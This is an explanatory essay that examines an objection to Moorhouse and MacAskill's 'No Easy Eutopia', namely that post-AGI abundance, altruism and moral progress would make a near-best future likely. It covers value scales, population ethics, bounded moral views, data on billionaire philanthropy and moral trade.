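# Does abundance make eutopia likely? An objection to "No Easy Eutopia"

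## The claim, the objection and what depends on the answer

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill wrote the essay *No Easy Eutopia* (August 2025) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI. They argue that only a narrow range of long-run futures comes close to the best that people could achieve, so a society could avoid extinction, grow enormously rich, leave its members free and contented, and still miss most of the value within its reach. A "eutopia", from a Greek root meaning "good", is a very good society that need not be perfect, as "utopia" suggests.

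An obvious objection is that abundance could make a near-best future the default outcome if humanity survives. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all the intellectual work that people do, could make the people who run society millions of times richer than they are now and end material want. People with nothing left to buy for themselves might then turn to helping others, and moral attitudes might keep improving as they have since the age of slavery.

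"No Easy Eutopia" is the second of five essays in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series about two ways to improve humanity's prospects. One is to prevent near-term catastrophes such as extinction, and the other is to improve the future that follows if humanity avoids them. MacAskill does not assume that only outcomes matter morally or that there are objective moral facts. Readers who doubt such facts exist can take "the correct moral view" to mean the preferences they would have after ideal reflection.

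### A scale for futures

To call one future a tenth as good as another, one needs a unit, and Moorhouse and MacAskill take theirs from gambles. They fix two points. Near-term extinction, with no morally valuable successor to humanity, has value 0, and a best feasible future has value 1. To value any other future F, look for the probability p at which a gamble, with chance p of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise, is exactly as good as getting F for certain. That probability is the value of F:

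v(F) = p, when F for certain is as good as a chance p of a best feasible future and a chance 1 − p of extinction.

If a guaranteed future F is just as good as a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of extinction, then F is worth 0.3. Futures worse than extinction have negative value.

The argument uses expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern based on one person's preferences, to rank prospects by their impartial goodness. It applies only to moral views that can compare any two prospects, which excludes views on which some futures are incomparable. Their rankings must not run in circles, and they must satisfy continuity (roughly, no outcome is infinitely better than another) and independence (mixing the same third outcome into two gambles never reverses their order).

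The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged by one moral view at a time and according to a probability distribution much better informed than anyone's today. This is a weaker standard than the best conceivable future. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. These cut-offs are only for convenience. Going from 10% to 20% adds as much value as going from 45% to 55%, even though only the second step crosses a cut-off.

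The essay's claim is harder to accept than it first sounds because of what it implies about gambles. Suppose a future is rich, peaceful and delightful, yet worth less than 0.5. Then a 60% chance of eutopia with a 40% chance of extinction would be better than having that future for sure, because the gamble is worth at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this implication, but add that a person may hope for the gamble and still think it wrong to impose such a risk on everybody else.

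A future with a low score need not be bleak. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* in April 2026, Moorhouse worried that describing futures as fractions of the best feasible value conveys the wrong mood. He wrote that a future at a hundred-thousandth of the best sounds barren but could be wildly better than the present, and that all the joy and discovery in it would be real.

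The test case is a future that Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia. At any time, a hundred billion people live on Earth or elsewhere, as they prefer, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that harms no one else, they don't suffer unnecessarily, and they have many groups and cultures to choose from. Science and technology advance without putting the world at risk. Bargaining and cooperation have replaced war. People have stopped and reversed environmental damage, so Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

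In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay for an online forum, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) test whether common-sense utopia is worth more than a tenth of the best future. They offer a choice between common-sense utopia for certain and a 10% chance of the very best future, with extinction otherwise. Their own intuitions strongly favor the certain option, but they conclude that those intuitions are mistaken.

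MacAskill had taken the intuition further in March 2025, in a written debate that Toby Tremlett hosted, the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). He imagined a similar society that never leaves the solar system and ends with the Sun in about five billion years. Humanity could in principle affect some 10²² stars. If value grows in proportion to the number of flourishing star systems, the solar-system society has about 1/10²² of the value of the best future. A one-in-10²² chance of filling every star, with extinction otherwise, would then be about as good as that society. MacAskill called such a conclusion "wild" and considered it the most troubling problem for classical utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total happiness. He also balked at trading the society for a 10% chance of one twenty times the size, which doubles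 the expected size, so the problem isn't limited to tiny probabilities. He had no positive theory to replace utilitarianism, since views on which each additional happy person counts for less also have serious problems.

### The island and the ship

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity to the crew of a ship bound for an uninhabited island. The crew is more likely to get there if the island is large and near, if the navigation works, and if the crew sets a course for it. If the ship carries small boats, part of the crew can land even when the rest do not want to. The boats stand for a world in which only some people hold the right moral view and reach a compromise with everyone else.

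*No Easy Eutopia* considers what fraction of the futures in which humanity survives are mostly great. Each future is weighted by how likely it would be if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. On the easy eutopia view, the fraction is large. Moral views that make it tiny (below 1%, say) are "fussy", and views that make it larger are "easygoing". The effort assumed to be absent is effort motivated by promoting the good *de dicto*. Someone with that motive aims at whatever is in fact best and changes course on learning that something else is better. A person who wants to help the poor, and would go on wanting it whatever the arguments showed, does not have that motive.

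A reader can agree that only a narrow range of possible futures would be great and still expect one of them to come about. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the companion essay by the same two authors, opens by granting this. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed at flight. Wings also evolved more than once without anyone aiming at flight. A low share of great futures among those nobody steers therefore does not settle how likely a great future is.

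### The objection

At its strongest, the objection from abundance attacks on both fronts. It consists of three claims.

Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves state the view that abundance and freedom are enough to make a society at least mostly great, and call it "easygoing liberalism". On this view, people need to be able to live the lives they want, but it makes little difference which lives they choose. Someone can hold this view and still think the present world is bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a person who is content in every respect except for severe chronic pain. Her life is far from ideal, but a cure would make it nearly ideal. The world could likewise be in a dreadful state and close to a tipping point.

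Wealth frees people to act on their altruism. Most people care at least a little about others, and their private wants run out sooner than the opportunities to do good. People who are millions of times richer could satisfy every personal wish and still have nearly all their wealth left.

Moral progress continues. Over a few centuries, prevailing opinion turned against slavery and towards democracy and women's equality. If the causes of that change persist, or if superintelligent advisers speed it up, later generations will correct errors that ours cannot see.

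The claim that abundance suffices is about which futures count as eutopia, and if true, it is enough to establish the objection. The claims about altruism and moral progress are about whether people would steer society towards such a future. These two claims depend on each other, because charitable spending would achieve little without a correct idea of the good to guide it, as would a correct idea without funding. To defeat the objection, a critic must show both that comfort and freedom fall well short of eutopia and that the combined argument about money and moral insight fails at some point.

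People hold versions of each claim, though few hold all three. While drafting the companion essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill found that "a surprising number" of their readers expected moral views to converge under reasonably good conditions. These readers thought most people with power would work out what makes the future valuable and want to bring it about. In its extreme form, this view implies that even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future. At the symposium, Lukas Gloor defended MacAskill's solar-system society because it secures continuity for the people who already exist, many of whom have life goals that need few resources. Gloor did not want other moral considerations to swamp that continuity. Tyler John, a philosopher and grantmaker who also took part, counted the likelihood of eutopia by default among the biggest disagreements in the field.

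The best-known independent statement is an older one, Paul Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013). Christiano, who later became prominent in AI safety research, predicted that altruistic values would become more influential. He argued that patient people, who care what the world will be like in a thousand years, save more, may have more children for the sake of the future, and use political power to shape distant events. Their preferences therefore gradually displace those of people who care about their own near future. He also thought that human concern tends to widen once basic needs are met.

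That supports the hope about altruism and some of the hope about moral progress, but not easygoing liberalism. Christiano suspected that self-interest would create far fewer happy people than the available resources allow, and that altruists would account for most of the value in the world even if they controlled 1% of its resources. His optimism was also modest by the measure used here. He guessed that, judged by his own values, a future shaped by successful bargaining among humanity's long-term interests would be perhaps ten times worse than one shaped by his values alone. If the latter counts as the best feasible future, the bargained future scores about 0.1, well below mostly great.

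### Why the answer matters

The dispute bears on what people who want to improve the long-run future should work on. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, the opening essay of the series, MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as a product:

value = Survival × Flourishing

Survival is the probability of avoiding a near-term catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Flourishing is the share of the best feasible value that humanity can expect to reach if it avoids one. MacAskill puts Survival at 0.8 and Flourishing at 0.1 for illustration, figures close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise that to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Increasing Flourishing to 1 without changing the risk would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Increasing Flourishing from 10% to 12.5%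 would do as much good as removing all the risk.

If the objection is right, Flourishing is already high and the comparison changes:

| Survival | Flourishing | Gain from perfect Survival | Gain from perfect Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

If Flourishing is 0.9, the priority reverses, and preventing catastrophe offers more than twice as much gain as improving the future. The two gains are equal when Flourishing equals Survival. If the expected future is only just mostly great, at 0.5, improving it still offers four times as much gain as making it safe. So proponents of abundance who want to restore the priority of survival have to show that the default is close to eutopia, unless they think survival is much less likely than 80%.

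Flourishing is an average, so it can be high for more than one reason. Nearly every future might be good, or good futures might be rare but people usually reach one. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, made a related point in a comment on the summary of "No Easy Eutopia". He argued that if the value of the future depends on many things all going right, even a tenfold improvement leaves almost all of that value lost. In his view, much more is at stake in worlds where wealth, better bargaining and better reasoning reliably lead to good outcomes, and the way to help there is to prevent disruption, for example by a capricious permanent dictatorship.

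MacAskill agreed where the good result comes from people converging on the right view, but disagreed where it comes from an undemanding morality. The maximum score is set at 1 for both an easygoing view and a fussy one, but this does not make the two maximums equally important. Someone unsure which view is correct therefore cannot just average the scores.

Scale is also only one consideration in choosing what to work on. MacAskill thinks the best argument against his position is that it is hard to do anything useful about Flourishing, and he claims only that Flourishing is in the same range of priority as Survival. In the 2026 discussion thread, a reader asked why anyone should aim at an island that humanity will probably miss when they could improve the ship and drift towards better waters. Moorhouse replied that he hoped the two approaches would lead to much the same actions in practice,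 and gave concentration of power as an example of something that looks bad under both.

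## Is a rich and free society already close to the best?

If easygoing liberalism is true, people who are rich, free and happy already have most of what matters, and nobody needs to aim at anything better. Moorhouse and MacAskill begin their case against this view by noting that, since the rise of agriculture, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals brutally. Prevailing moral beliefs, rather than a shortage of resources, sustained these practices, and often even the victims didn't see them as wrong. Incomes have since risen enormously, yet tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

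"No Easy Eutopia" adds that religious conservatives, socialists, environmentalists and opponents of abortion can all see today's world as a moral catastrophe, for different reasons. These complaints can't all be right, and a liberal will reject several of them. They are better evidence that people easily overlook serious flaws than that any particular society has one. Common-sense utopia excludes war, poverty and cruelty by definition, so the argument depends on flaws that could remain in such a society.

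### Flaws that comfort would hide

Nobody in common-sense utopia would suffer because it was small. But if more flourishing lives make the world better, a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as a flourishing solar system. Creating people around distant stars doesn't benefit people who already exist, so they have no selfish reason to do it.

Size also raises the question of how to compare populations, the subject of population ethics. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of its members' wellbeing. The ideal might then be a vast number of beings with modest wellbeing, and a small population with superb lives would miss almost all the value. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, and a life below it makes the world worse. A future full of happy but very short-lived digital beings might then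 have negative value. As MacAskill and Moorhouse note in their summary, philosophers have proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy all of a certain set of axioms, though each seems obvious on its own.

Common-sense utopia contains little suffering among digital minds, but what rights they would have remains open. Humans might own them, as they own software today. The minds could enjoy their work and still be far worse off than they might have been. If death is bad in itself, switching them off would be an enormous loss, and owning a being with moral status might be wrong even if the being is content. If digital minds instead had full rights, they could multiply faster than people and soon hold most of the votes, which might destroy nearly everything worthwhile if distinctively human values matter.

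A society could also be wrong about what makes a life go well, even if everyone in it is perfectly satisfied. Hedonists think only conscious experience counts. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and preference theorists care about whether people get what they want. Today, money, health and education help on all three theories, but a civilisation able to design new minds could create lives that are good on one theory and bad on another. It might build machines that feel constant bliss but learn nothing and have no friends, and their lives would be nearly worthless on an objective-list theory. Or its people might live rich lives of achievement and friendship, while a hedonist would think the same resources could have supported far more bliss.

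Moorhouse and MacAskill list many other possible errors, such as dividing up space badly, banning the most valuable pleasures, or filling the universe with near-identical lives. They say that for most of these, no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view. An easygoing liberal can reply that many of these are not flaws, because whatever lives people freely choose are good enough. This reply is weakest for digital minds, because letting people live as they wish requires deciding who counts as a person.

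### Value as a product

One error could cost most of the value if the good features of a society multiply rather than add up. A world of happy, free clones might fall far short of the best for lack of diversity, however happy and free they were. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors:

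value = x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄ × x₅

Each factor averages 0.5, so the average value is 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. A future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034. High scores on most factors don't help much if one is very low. For example, the six numbers 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

A perfect score is practically unattainable in this model, so Moorhouse and MacAskill compare futures with the 99.9th percentile, 0.48. About 1.5% of futures reach half of that. However, they define the best feasible future by the 99.99th percentile, about 0.64, and only about 0.6% of futures reach half of that. The average future has about 7% of the value at the 99.9th percentile and 5% of the value at the 99.99th. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured the factors.

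An objector can therefore assume instead that abundance lifts every factor to at least 0.8, with any value from there to 1 equally likely. The average future would then have a value of 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and the worst possible future would still have a value of 0.33. Most futures would be mostly great, but few would be near-best, because reaching 0.9 with five equal factors requires each to be about 0.98.

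The factors might also rise and fall together, for example because a wise society gets many things right at once. In a comment on the summary, Moorhouse pointed out that such correlation can greatly increase the expected value of the future without raising the average of any single factor. If all five factors always have the same value, the average product is 1/6, more than five times the original figure.

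So the dispute is about whether abundance raises these factors. Wealth should improve health, comfort and freedom from drudgery, but it's much less clear why it would correct a mistaken population ethics or settle the status of digital minds. If abundance perfects three of the five factors and leaves two to chance, the average value is only 0.25.

James Brobin, a reader of the series, objected that the model leaves out futures worse than extinction. The model multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, so its result can't be negative, but a civilisation could spread suffering wildlife across the universe or deny moral consideration to digital beings. In such futures, greater power and wealth could do harm. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Brobin also asked about the series' assumption of a positive future. Moorhouse answered that he and MacAskill don't dismiss negative futures or think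 them very unlikely, and had set them aside to keep the argument focused. Including them would lower the average value of the future, which makes it harder to argue that abundance makes eutopia likely.

### Which moral views are easygoing?

On a sufficiently lenient moral view, even real flaws might reduce a society's value only slightly. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore classify moral views by how the greatest achievable value grows with available resources. It grows in proportion to resources on linear views, and never exceeds a fixed maximum on bounded ones. They set aside other views as less plausible and fussier than these two kinds.

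| Moral view | What a mostly-great future requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Most accessible resources, put to almost exactly the best use | Fussy |
| Bounded over the whole universe | Practically the same as a linear view | Fussy |
| Bounded for humanity's contribution, with goods and bads counted separately | Almost no bads; one part in 10²² can spoil it | Fussy |
| Bounded for humanity's contribution, with goods and bads counted jointly | Enough goods left over after subtracting the bads | Easygoing |

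About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Even a society that filled every galaxy could still fall far short, because the best use of resources may be far better than almost any other. Moorhouse and MacAskill support this partly with reports of extreme experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next.

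That is weak evidence about the minds of the far future, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think Russell was probably exaggerating. But their argument doesn't depend on certainty, because even a modest chance that some uses of resources are enormously better than the rest widens the expected gap between the best use and a typical one.

Setting a maximum on the value of the whole universe changes little in practice. The universe may be infinite and probably contains many other civilisations, so humanity can alter only a tiny part of the total. Value rises ever more slowly towards the maximum, but over the small range that humanity can affect, it rises almost in a straight line.

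An easygoing view therefore needs a limit on humanity's own contribution, low enough for people to get near it. It also matters how the view combines goods, such as flourishing lives, with bads, such as lives of suffering. Let g be the quantity of goods, b the quantity of bads, and f a function that starts at 0 and levels off towards 1. If the view treats goods and bads symmetrically, the two ways of combining them are:

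- **Separate counting:** value = f(g) − f(b)
- **Joint counting:** value = f(g − b)

Suppose the unit is the goods of one common-sense utopia around one star, and f(1) = 0.5, so that this society only just counts as mostly great. Suppose also that people settle all 10²² stars within reach and devote one star's worth of resources to bads. With separate counting, the goods contribute almost 1 and the bads subtract 0.5, so the total is just under 0.5, and a civilisation that is almost entirely good narrowly misses being mostly great. With joint counting, the bads are negligible next to the goods, so the value is almost 1.

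If goods and bads are counted separately, growth can even ruin a good society. If 1% of resources around every star went to bads, f(g) and f(b) would both be close to 1, so the total would be near 0. The fussiness of this view therefore depends on people settling many stars, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider feasible and even likely. A society that stayed small and had very few bads could still be mostly great.

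### The case against joint counting

Joint counting gives the objector what easygoing liberalism needs, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it has serious problems. One is that if we consider only the difference humanity makes, we can prefer one gamble even when the other gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some levels.

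"No Easy Eutopia" calls another problem "scale-tipping". Suppose N units of goods offset one unit of bads. A future with a million galaxies of bads and N million galaxies of goods would then be no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make this future mostly great. It seems strange that such a small change could matter so much.

Joint counting also has trouble with very bad futures. If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, a tiny chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one, so the view may favour human extinction. If there is a limit, a world close to it can't get much worse. The view could then recommend a 50–50 gamble between adding an arbitrarily large amount of suffering and adding enough goods to offset the suffering already there. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in the summary that every view with an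 upper limit on value has problems of this kind, so they aren't specific to joint counting.

Oscar Delaney, commenting on the summary, proposed a view that avoids scale-tipping. It multiplies average wellbeing by a function of population that rises ever more slowly. When average wellbeing is negative, value instead falls in proportion to population. In the example of the cancelling galaxies, average wellbeing is about zero, and one more happy star system barely changes the average or the population. Delaney also doubted that separate counting makes sense, because it is unclear whether to count moments, whole lives or galaxies.

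MacAskill replied that this was the simplest kind of "variable-value" view, which Yew-Kwang Ng originally proposed, and agreed that it avoids scale-tipping. He raised three other problems. The view must consider only humanity's contribution, or it becomes linear in practice. It would probably make near-term extinction look very good in expectation. And it violates separability, the principle that which option is better shouldn't depend on people the choice doesn't affect. For instance, whether to create a new population could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Delaney accepted that these were important weaknesses and said they were partly why he favoured the total view. His proposal still matters to the objection because it shows that an easygoing view can avoid the oddest feature of joint counting.

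MacAskill has since developed a bounded view himself. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on work with Christian Tarsney, he proposes that an experience or life adds less value when many similar ones already exist. The limit on value helps the view avoid fanaticism, the preference for a minuscule chance of enormous value over a guaranteed excellent outcome. The view also violates separability, though MacAskill argues that it does so more mildly than Ng's. He thinks the strongest argument against his proposal concerns highly negative worlds, but that any theory must accept fanaticism, give up maximising expected value, or sometimes treat vast additional suffering as making the world almost no worse. If he is right, awkward results about terrible worlds can't by themselves rule out an easygoing view.

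But the new view doesn't make eutopia easy. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* (2026), MacAskill wrote that a future of joyful and highly diverse lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if those lives were all human-inspired, with no AI or alien-like forms of life. Common-sense utopia could fall short in this way despite its variety of groups and cultures. So an objector who rejects linear views because they are fanatical still has to show that the right alternative is easygoing.

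### Averaging across moral views

Someone unsure which moral view is correct might hope that an average favours the objection. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a person who gives equal credence to three utilitarian views and scores four futures on each:

| Moral view | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
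| Bounded above and below | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Bounded above only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The average score of common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.533, so it seems to be mostly great. But this calculation assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that assumption with an example from astronomy. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the universe people could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On the unbounded view, that discovery made the best feasible future vastly better. If the score of that future must stay at 1, the scores of familiar goods shrink accordingly. The unbounded view would then lose almost all its influence on ordinary choices because the universe turned out to be bigger, which would be absurd.

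Alternatively, we can compare the views two at a time. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above seem to agree about how bad suffering is, so the worst future should be equally bad on both. To make it so, we multiply the whole unbounded row by 10,000. The two bounded views seem to agree about positive futures, so their rows stay the same. The best feasible future now averages (10,000 + 1 + 1) / 3, and common-sense utopia averages (1 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3. Common-sense utopia is therefore worth about 0.00026 of the best, instead of 0.533, even though the credences have not changed.

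The choice of scale can also reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The cautious option wins easily if the gap between extinction and the best future is the same size on every view, but the ambitious one wins easily under the pairwise method. A statistical method that gives each view's scores the same spread puts the cautious option slightly ahead.

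Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the fairest methods give unbounded views more influence over choices between positive futures, but they don't press the point. They mention a possible reply that, by those views' own standards, their influence might be better saved for possible worlds where people could create far more value than in this one, so they should have little influence here. In any case, a method for acting under uncertainty determines how much weight to give the possibility that common-sense utopia is close to the best, but can't show that it is.

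### The case for the sure thing

The theory implies that a 10% chance of the best future is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, so people should hope for a gamble that will probably destroy everything. An objector can also treat this implication as evidence that one of the theory's premises is false, especially since MacAskill and Moorhouse are themselves drawn to the guaranteed utopia.

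Moorhouse and MacAskill reply partly that people often believe one more improvement would make their lives almost ideal, then get used to it and notice how much better things could still be. People might do the same in common-sense utopia, so its apparent closeness to the best could be an illusion. But they also warn that bias easily distorts judgements about the far future, because neither experience nor theory constrains them much. That warning applies equally to the judgements that support linear views. The intuition about the gamble therefore still counts as evidence against those views, though it doesn't show which easygoing view should replace them.

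The objector could instead deny that every pair of futures can be compared. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that assuming they can is a very substantive assumption. The objector could then refuse to call the gamble better, but without a common scale, they also couldn't claim that common-sense utopia has more than half the value of the best future.

Moorhouse leaves some room for an easygoing position. In the April 2026 *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he described someone who needs only their own part of the universe to be as they want it, provided the rest contains nothing morally repugnant. He thought such positions might be less tenable than they first appear, but "not totally doomed". He also stressed that the good in a low-scoring future could still far exceed everything people have achieved so far. That makes the low score easier to accept, but it also means that people would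 be risking a great deal by taking the gamble.

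## Would great wealth be spent on the good?

If most of the possible value requires more than comfort and freedom, a great future depends on what rich people do with the resources they don't need. The objector expects them to give most of those resources away once their own wants are satisfied.

### Diminishing returns

Suppose a person with wealth W spends c on themselves, gives away the rest, and has the following satisfaction:

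satisfaction = ln(c) + a(W − c)

Suppose someone values spending c dollars on themselves at ln(c), and values each dollar they give away at a. An extra dollar of personal spending adds about 1/c, which shrinks as c grows, so they spend on themselves until c reaches 1/a and give away the rest. If 1/a is $10 million, they give nothing with a fortune of $5 million, half with $20 million, and 99.9% with $10 billion. Someone who puts a hundredth as much weight on giving would keep $1 billion, but would still give away 99.9% of a trillion dollars. So even weak altruism seems to be enough, provided people get rich enough.

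Moorhouse and MacAskill accept much of this in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. If people decide deliberately how to use the resources of the cosmos, they will devote most of them to the wants that diminish most slowly as they are satisfied. But those wants may be selfish. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies, or compete indefinitely with rivals to own the most galaxy-sized artworks.

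To include such a good in the example, let g be the amount given away, s the amount spent on the new selfish good, and b the weight on each dollar of s:

satisfaction = ln(c) + a·g + b·s, where c + g + s = W

The weights a and b don't shrink as spending grows, so all the money left after ordinary consumption goes to the use with the larger weight. Getting richer doesn't change which weight is larger. A person with $10 billion who would otherwise give away 99.9% gives nothing if b is 1% larger than a, but still gives 99.9% if b is 1% smaller.

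These examples show that unlimited selfish wants are coherent, but not that they are common. Few people today want a thousand copies of themselves, though more might if copies were available. Unlimited wants can also be ideological. Someone who wants as many worlds as possible to follow their religion may spend heavily on spreading it without asking whether that is the best use of the money.

### What billionaires do with their money

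Billionaires come closer than anyone else today to having nothing left to buy. Moorhouse and MacAskill took their total wealth to be about $16 trillion and assumed a 5% real return, which comes to $800 billion a year. They estimated billionaires' giving from that of all people worth more than $30 million, who gave about $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth, so if they give in proportion to their wealth, they give almost $50 billion a year, or about 6% of the assumed income. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that wealth is barely correlated with the share of spending that goes to charity, and that the correlation may even be negative within rich countries.

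Newer figures give a similar result. The Swiss bank UBS (2026) counted 3,302 billionaires with a total of $19.7 trillion, up from $15.8 trillion a year earlier. The total on the Forbes list, which Moorhouse and MacAskill used, was $20.1 trillion in March (Bernama, 2026, *Global billionaire wealth tops US$20 trillion as Forbes list hits record 3,428*). The data firm Altrata estimated that Americans worth at least $30 million gave about $107 billion in 2025, 43% of the world total for people that rich (Randall, 2026, *US ultra wealthy gave $107bn in 2025 as philanthropy reshapes wealth planning*). The world total was therefore about $249 billion, and a quarter of that is $62 billion. This is 6% of a 5% return on the 2026 fortunes, or 8% of the same return on the previous year's fortunes, which better match the date of the gifts.

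In the worked example, anyone with more than $10 million gives away every additional dollar. Real billionaires became $3.9 trillion richer in the latest year, more than 60 times what they gave in 2025. However, annual gifts exclude bequests. Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026) put charitable bequests in the United States at $62 billion that year, including $3.1 billion from the estate of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who had died seven years earlier. Billionaires also reinvest most of their income. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly estimate that philanthropy may be 20–50% of what billionaires actually spend, which looks much better for the objector than 6%.

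However, tax relief makes gifts cheaper for the giver. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) say in *Gilded Giving 2026*, a report critical of big philanthropy, that American taxpayers subsidise up to 73 cents of each dollar the ultra-wealthy donate.

The averages also hide large differences between people. George Soros has given away an estimated 76% of his fortune (Lake 2026, *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*). MacKenzie Scott gave $7 billion in 2025, more than a third of the $19.2 billion that Americans gave in "megagifts" (Lake 2026, *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts*). Some people evidently behave roughly as the simple model predicts, but most billionaires don't.

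Billionaires probably haven't run out of things to want. UBS surveyed 111 of its billionaire clients, and nearly three-quarters planned to put more money into "moonshots", which are ambitious and very uncertain ventures in fields such as AI, space and longevity. Their reasons included financial value and solving social and environmental problems, so this money is neither plain consumption nor charity. After AGI there might be far more to buy, including a much longer life, but the buyers would also be vastly richer than any billionaire now. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the giving figures as weak evidence. They still expect altruism's share of resources to grow, but see no strong reason to think it will become most of the total.

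### Getting there by self-interest

Perhaps the future could go very well without anyone giving anything away. Adam Smith wrote that the butcher, the brewer and the baker provide our dinner because they look after their own interests. Hardly anyone in history set out to make the whole world rich, yet it became much richer because trade benefits both sides. If people pursued what was truly good for them, their lives might likewise keep improving until the future was close to the best.

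For that to work, what is good for each person has to match what is good overall very closely. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two assumptions that would make such a match plausible. One is that the value of a future is the total wellbeing in it. The other is that people directly perceive how good their experiences are, and so tend to recognise good ones as good. Self-interested people might then all discover and choose the best experiences. But those experiences may be impossible for a human mind, just as a bat can't find out what being human is like without ceasing to be a bat. In that case, people could create them only for other beings, and self-interest gives them no reason to do so.

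If either assumption is false, self-interest is more likely to diverge from the overall good. The owner of digital servants profits from their work even if their lives are barely worth living. Nobody gains personally from filling a remote galaxy with happy strangers, and the beauty of nature might have value even if it benefits no one. People might also turn down what is best for them. If pleasure is all that matters in a life, the ideal might be to become a machine for producing pleasure, which many people would refuse to do.

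Selfish projects would produce some good things along the way, such as knowledge, which almost any plan requires. But people who want knowledge only as a means will probably produce less of it than people who value it for its own sake, just as someone who buys books to become well read will end up with fewer than someone who wants to own as many as possible.

### Moral trade

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about moral trade, in which people with different values make exchanges that improve the world by everyone's standards. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering.

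In the essay's cosmic version, most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants the greatest total happiness. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia, the minority gets all the other galaxies within reach, and each side has nearly everything it wanted. This could happen even if the minority were very small. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider cases in which as few as one person in a million holds the right moral view and acts on it. Advanced AI could help by finding good deals, negotiating them with little effort and making contracts that nobody can break. Groups could also trade because they differ over timing or risk, or they could share resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might jointly create beings that have both. Forethought presents this kind of compromise as the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future if the target is narrow.

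The Milky Way bargain works because the majority hardly cares about distant galaxies. If both groups hold linear views, every extra galaxy matters to both. Neither can then gain much from a trade, compared with keeping its own share, unless some use of the resources is close to ideal for both. Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. Two people who care about worship but follow different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

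On a linear view, the value of the future therefore depends heavily on how much the people with the right view own before trading starts. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in N has the right altruistic preferences, then about ten in N of the people with linear preferences of any kind have them. If N is 1,000, about 1% of people with linear preferences have the right ones. If everyone with linear preferences then got an equal share of the universe, and the others used theirs in ways worth almost nothing, the future would score about 0.01.

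Abundance can make bargaining harder too. Today many people would give up a claim to distant galaxies in return for health, safety and a good home. Once they have all these, only their unlimited wants remain, and a small amount of resources won't satisfy those. Forethought points out that the same bargaining procedure can produce very different results before and after people become rich.

If a few people control everything, it is less likely that any of them holds the right moral view, and everyone else has nothing to trade. Majority rule is also risky, because a majority could ban activities that it cares little about but that a minority rightly considers extremely valuable.

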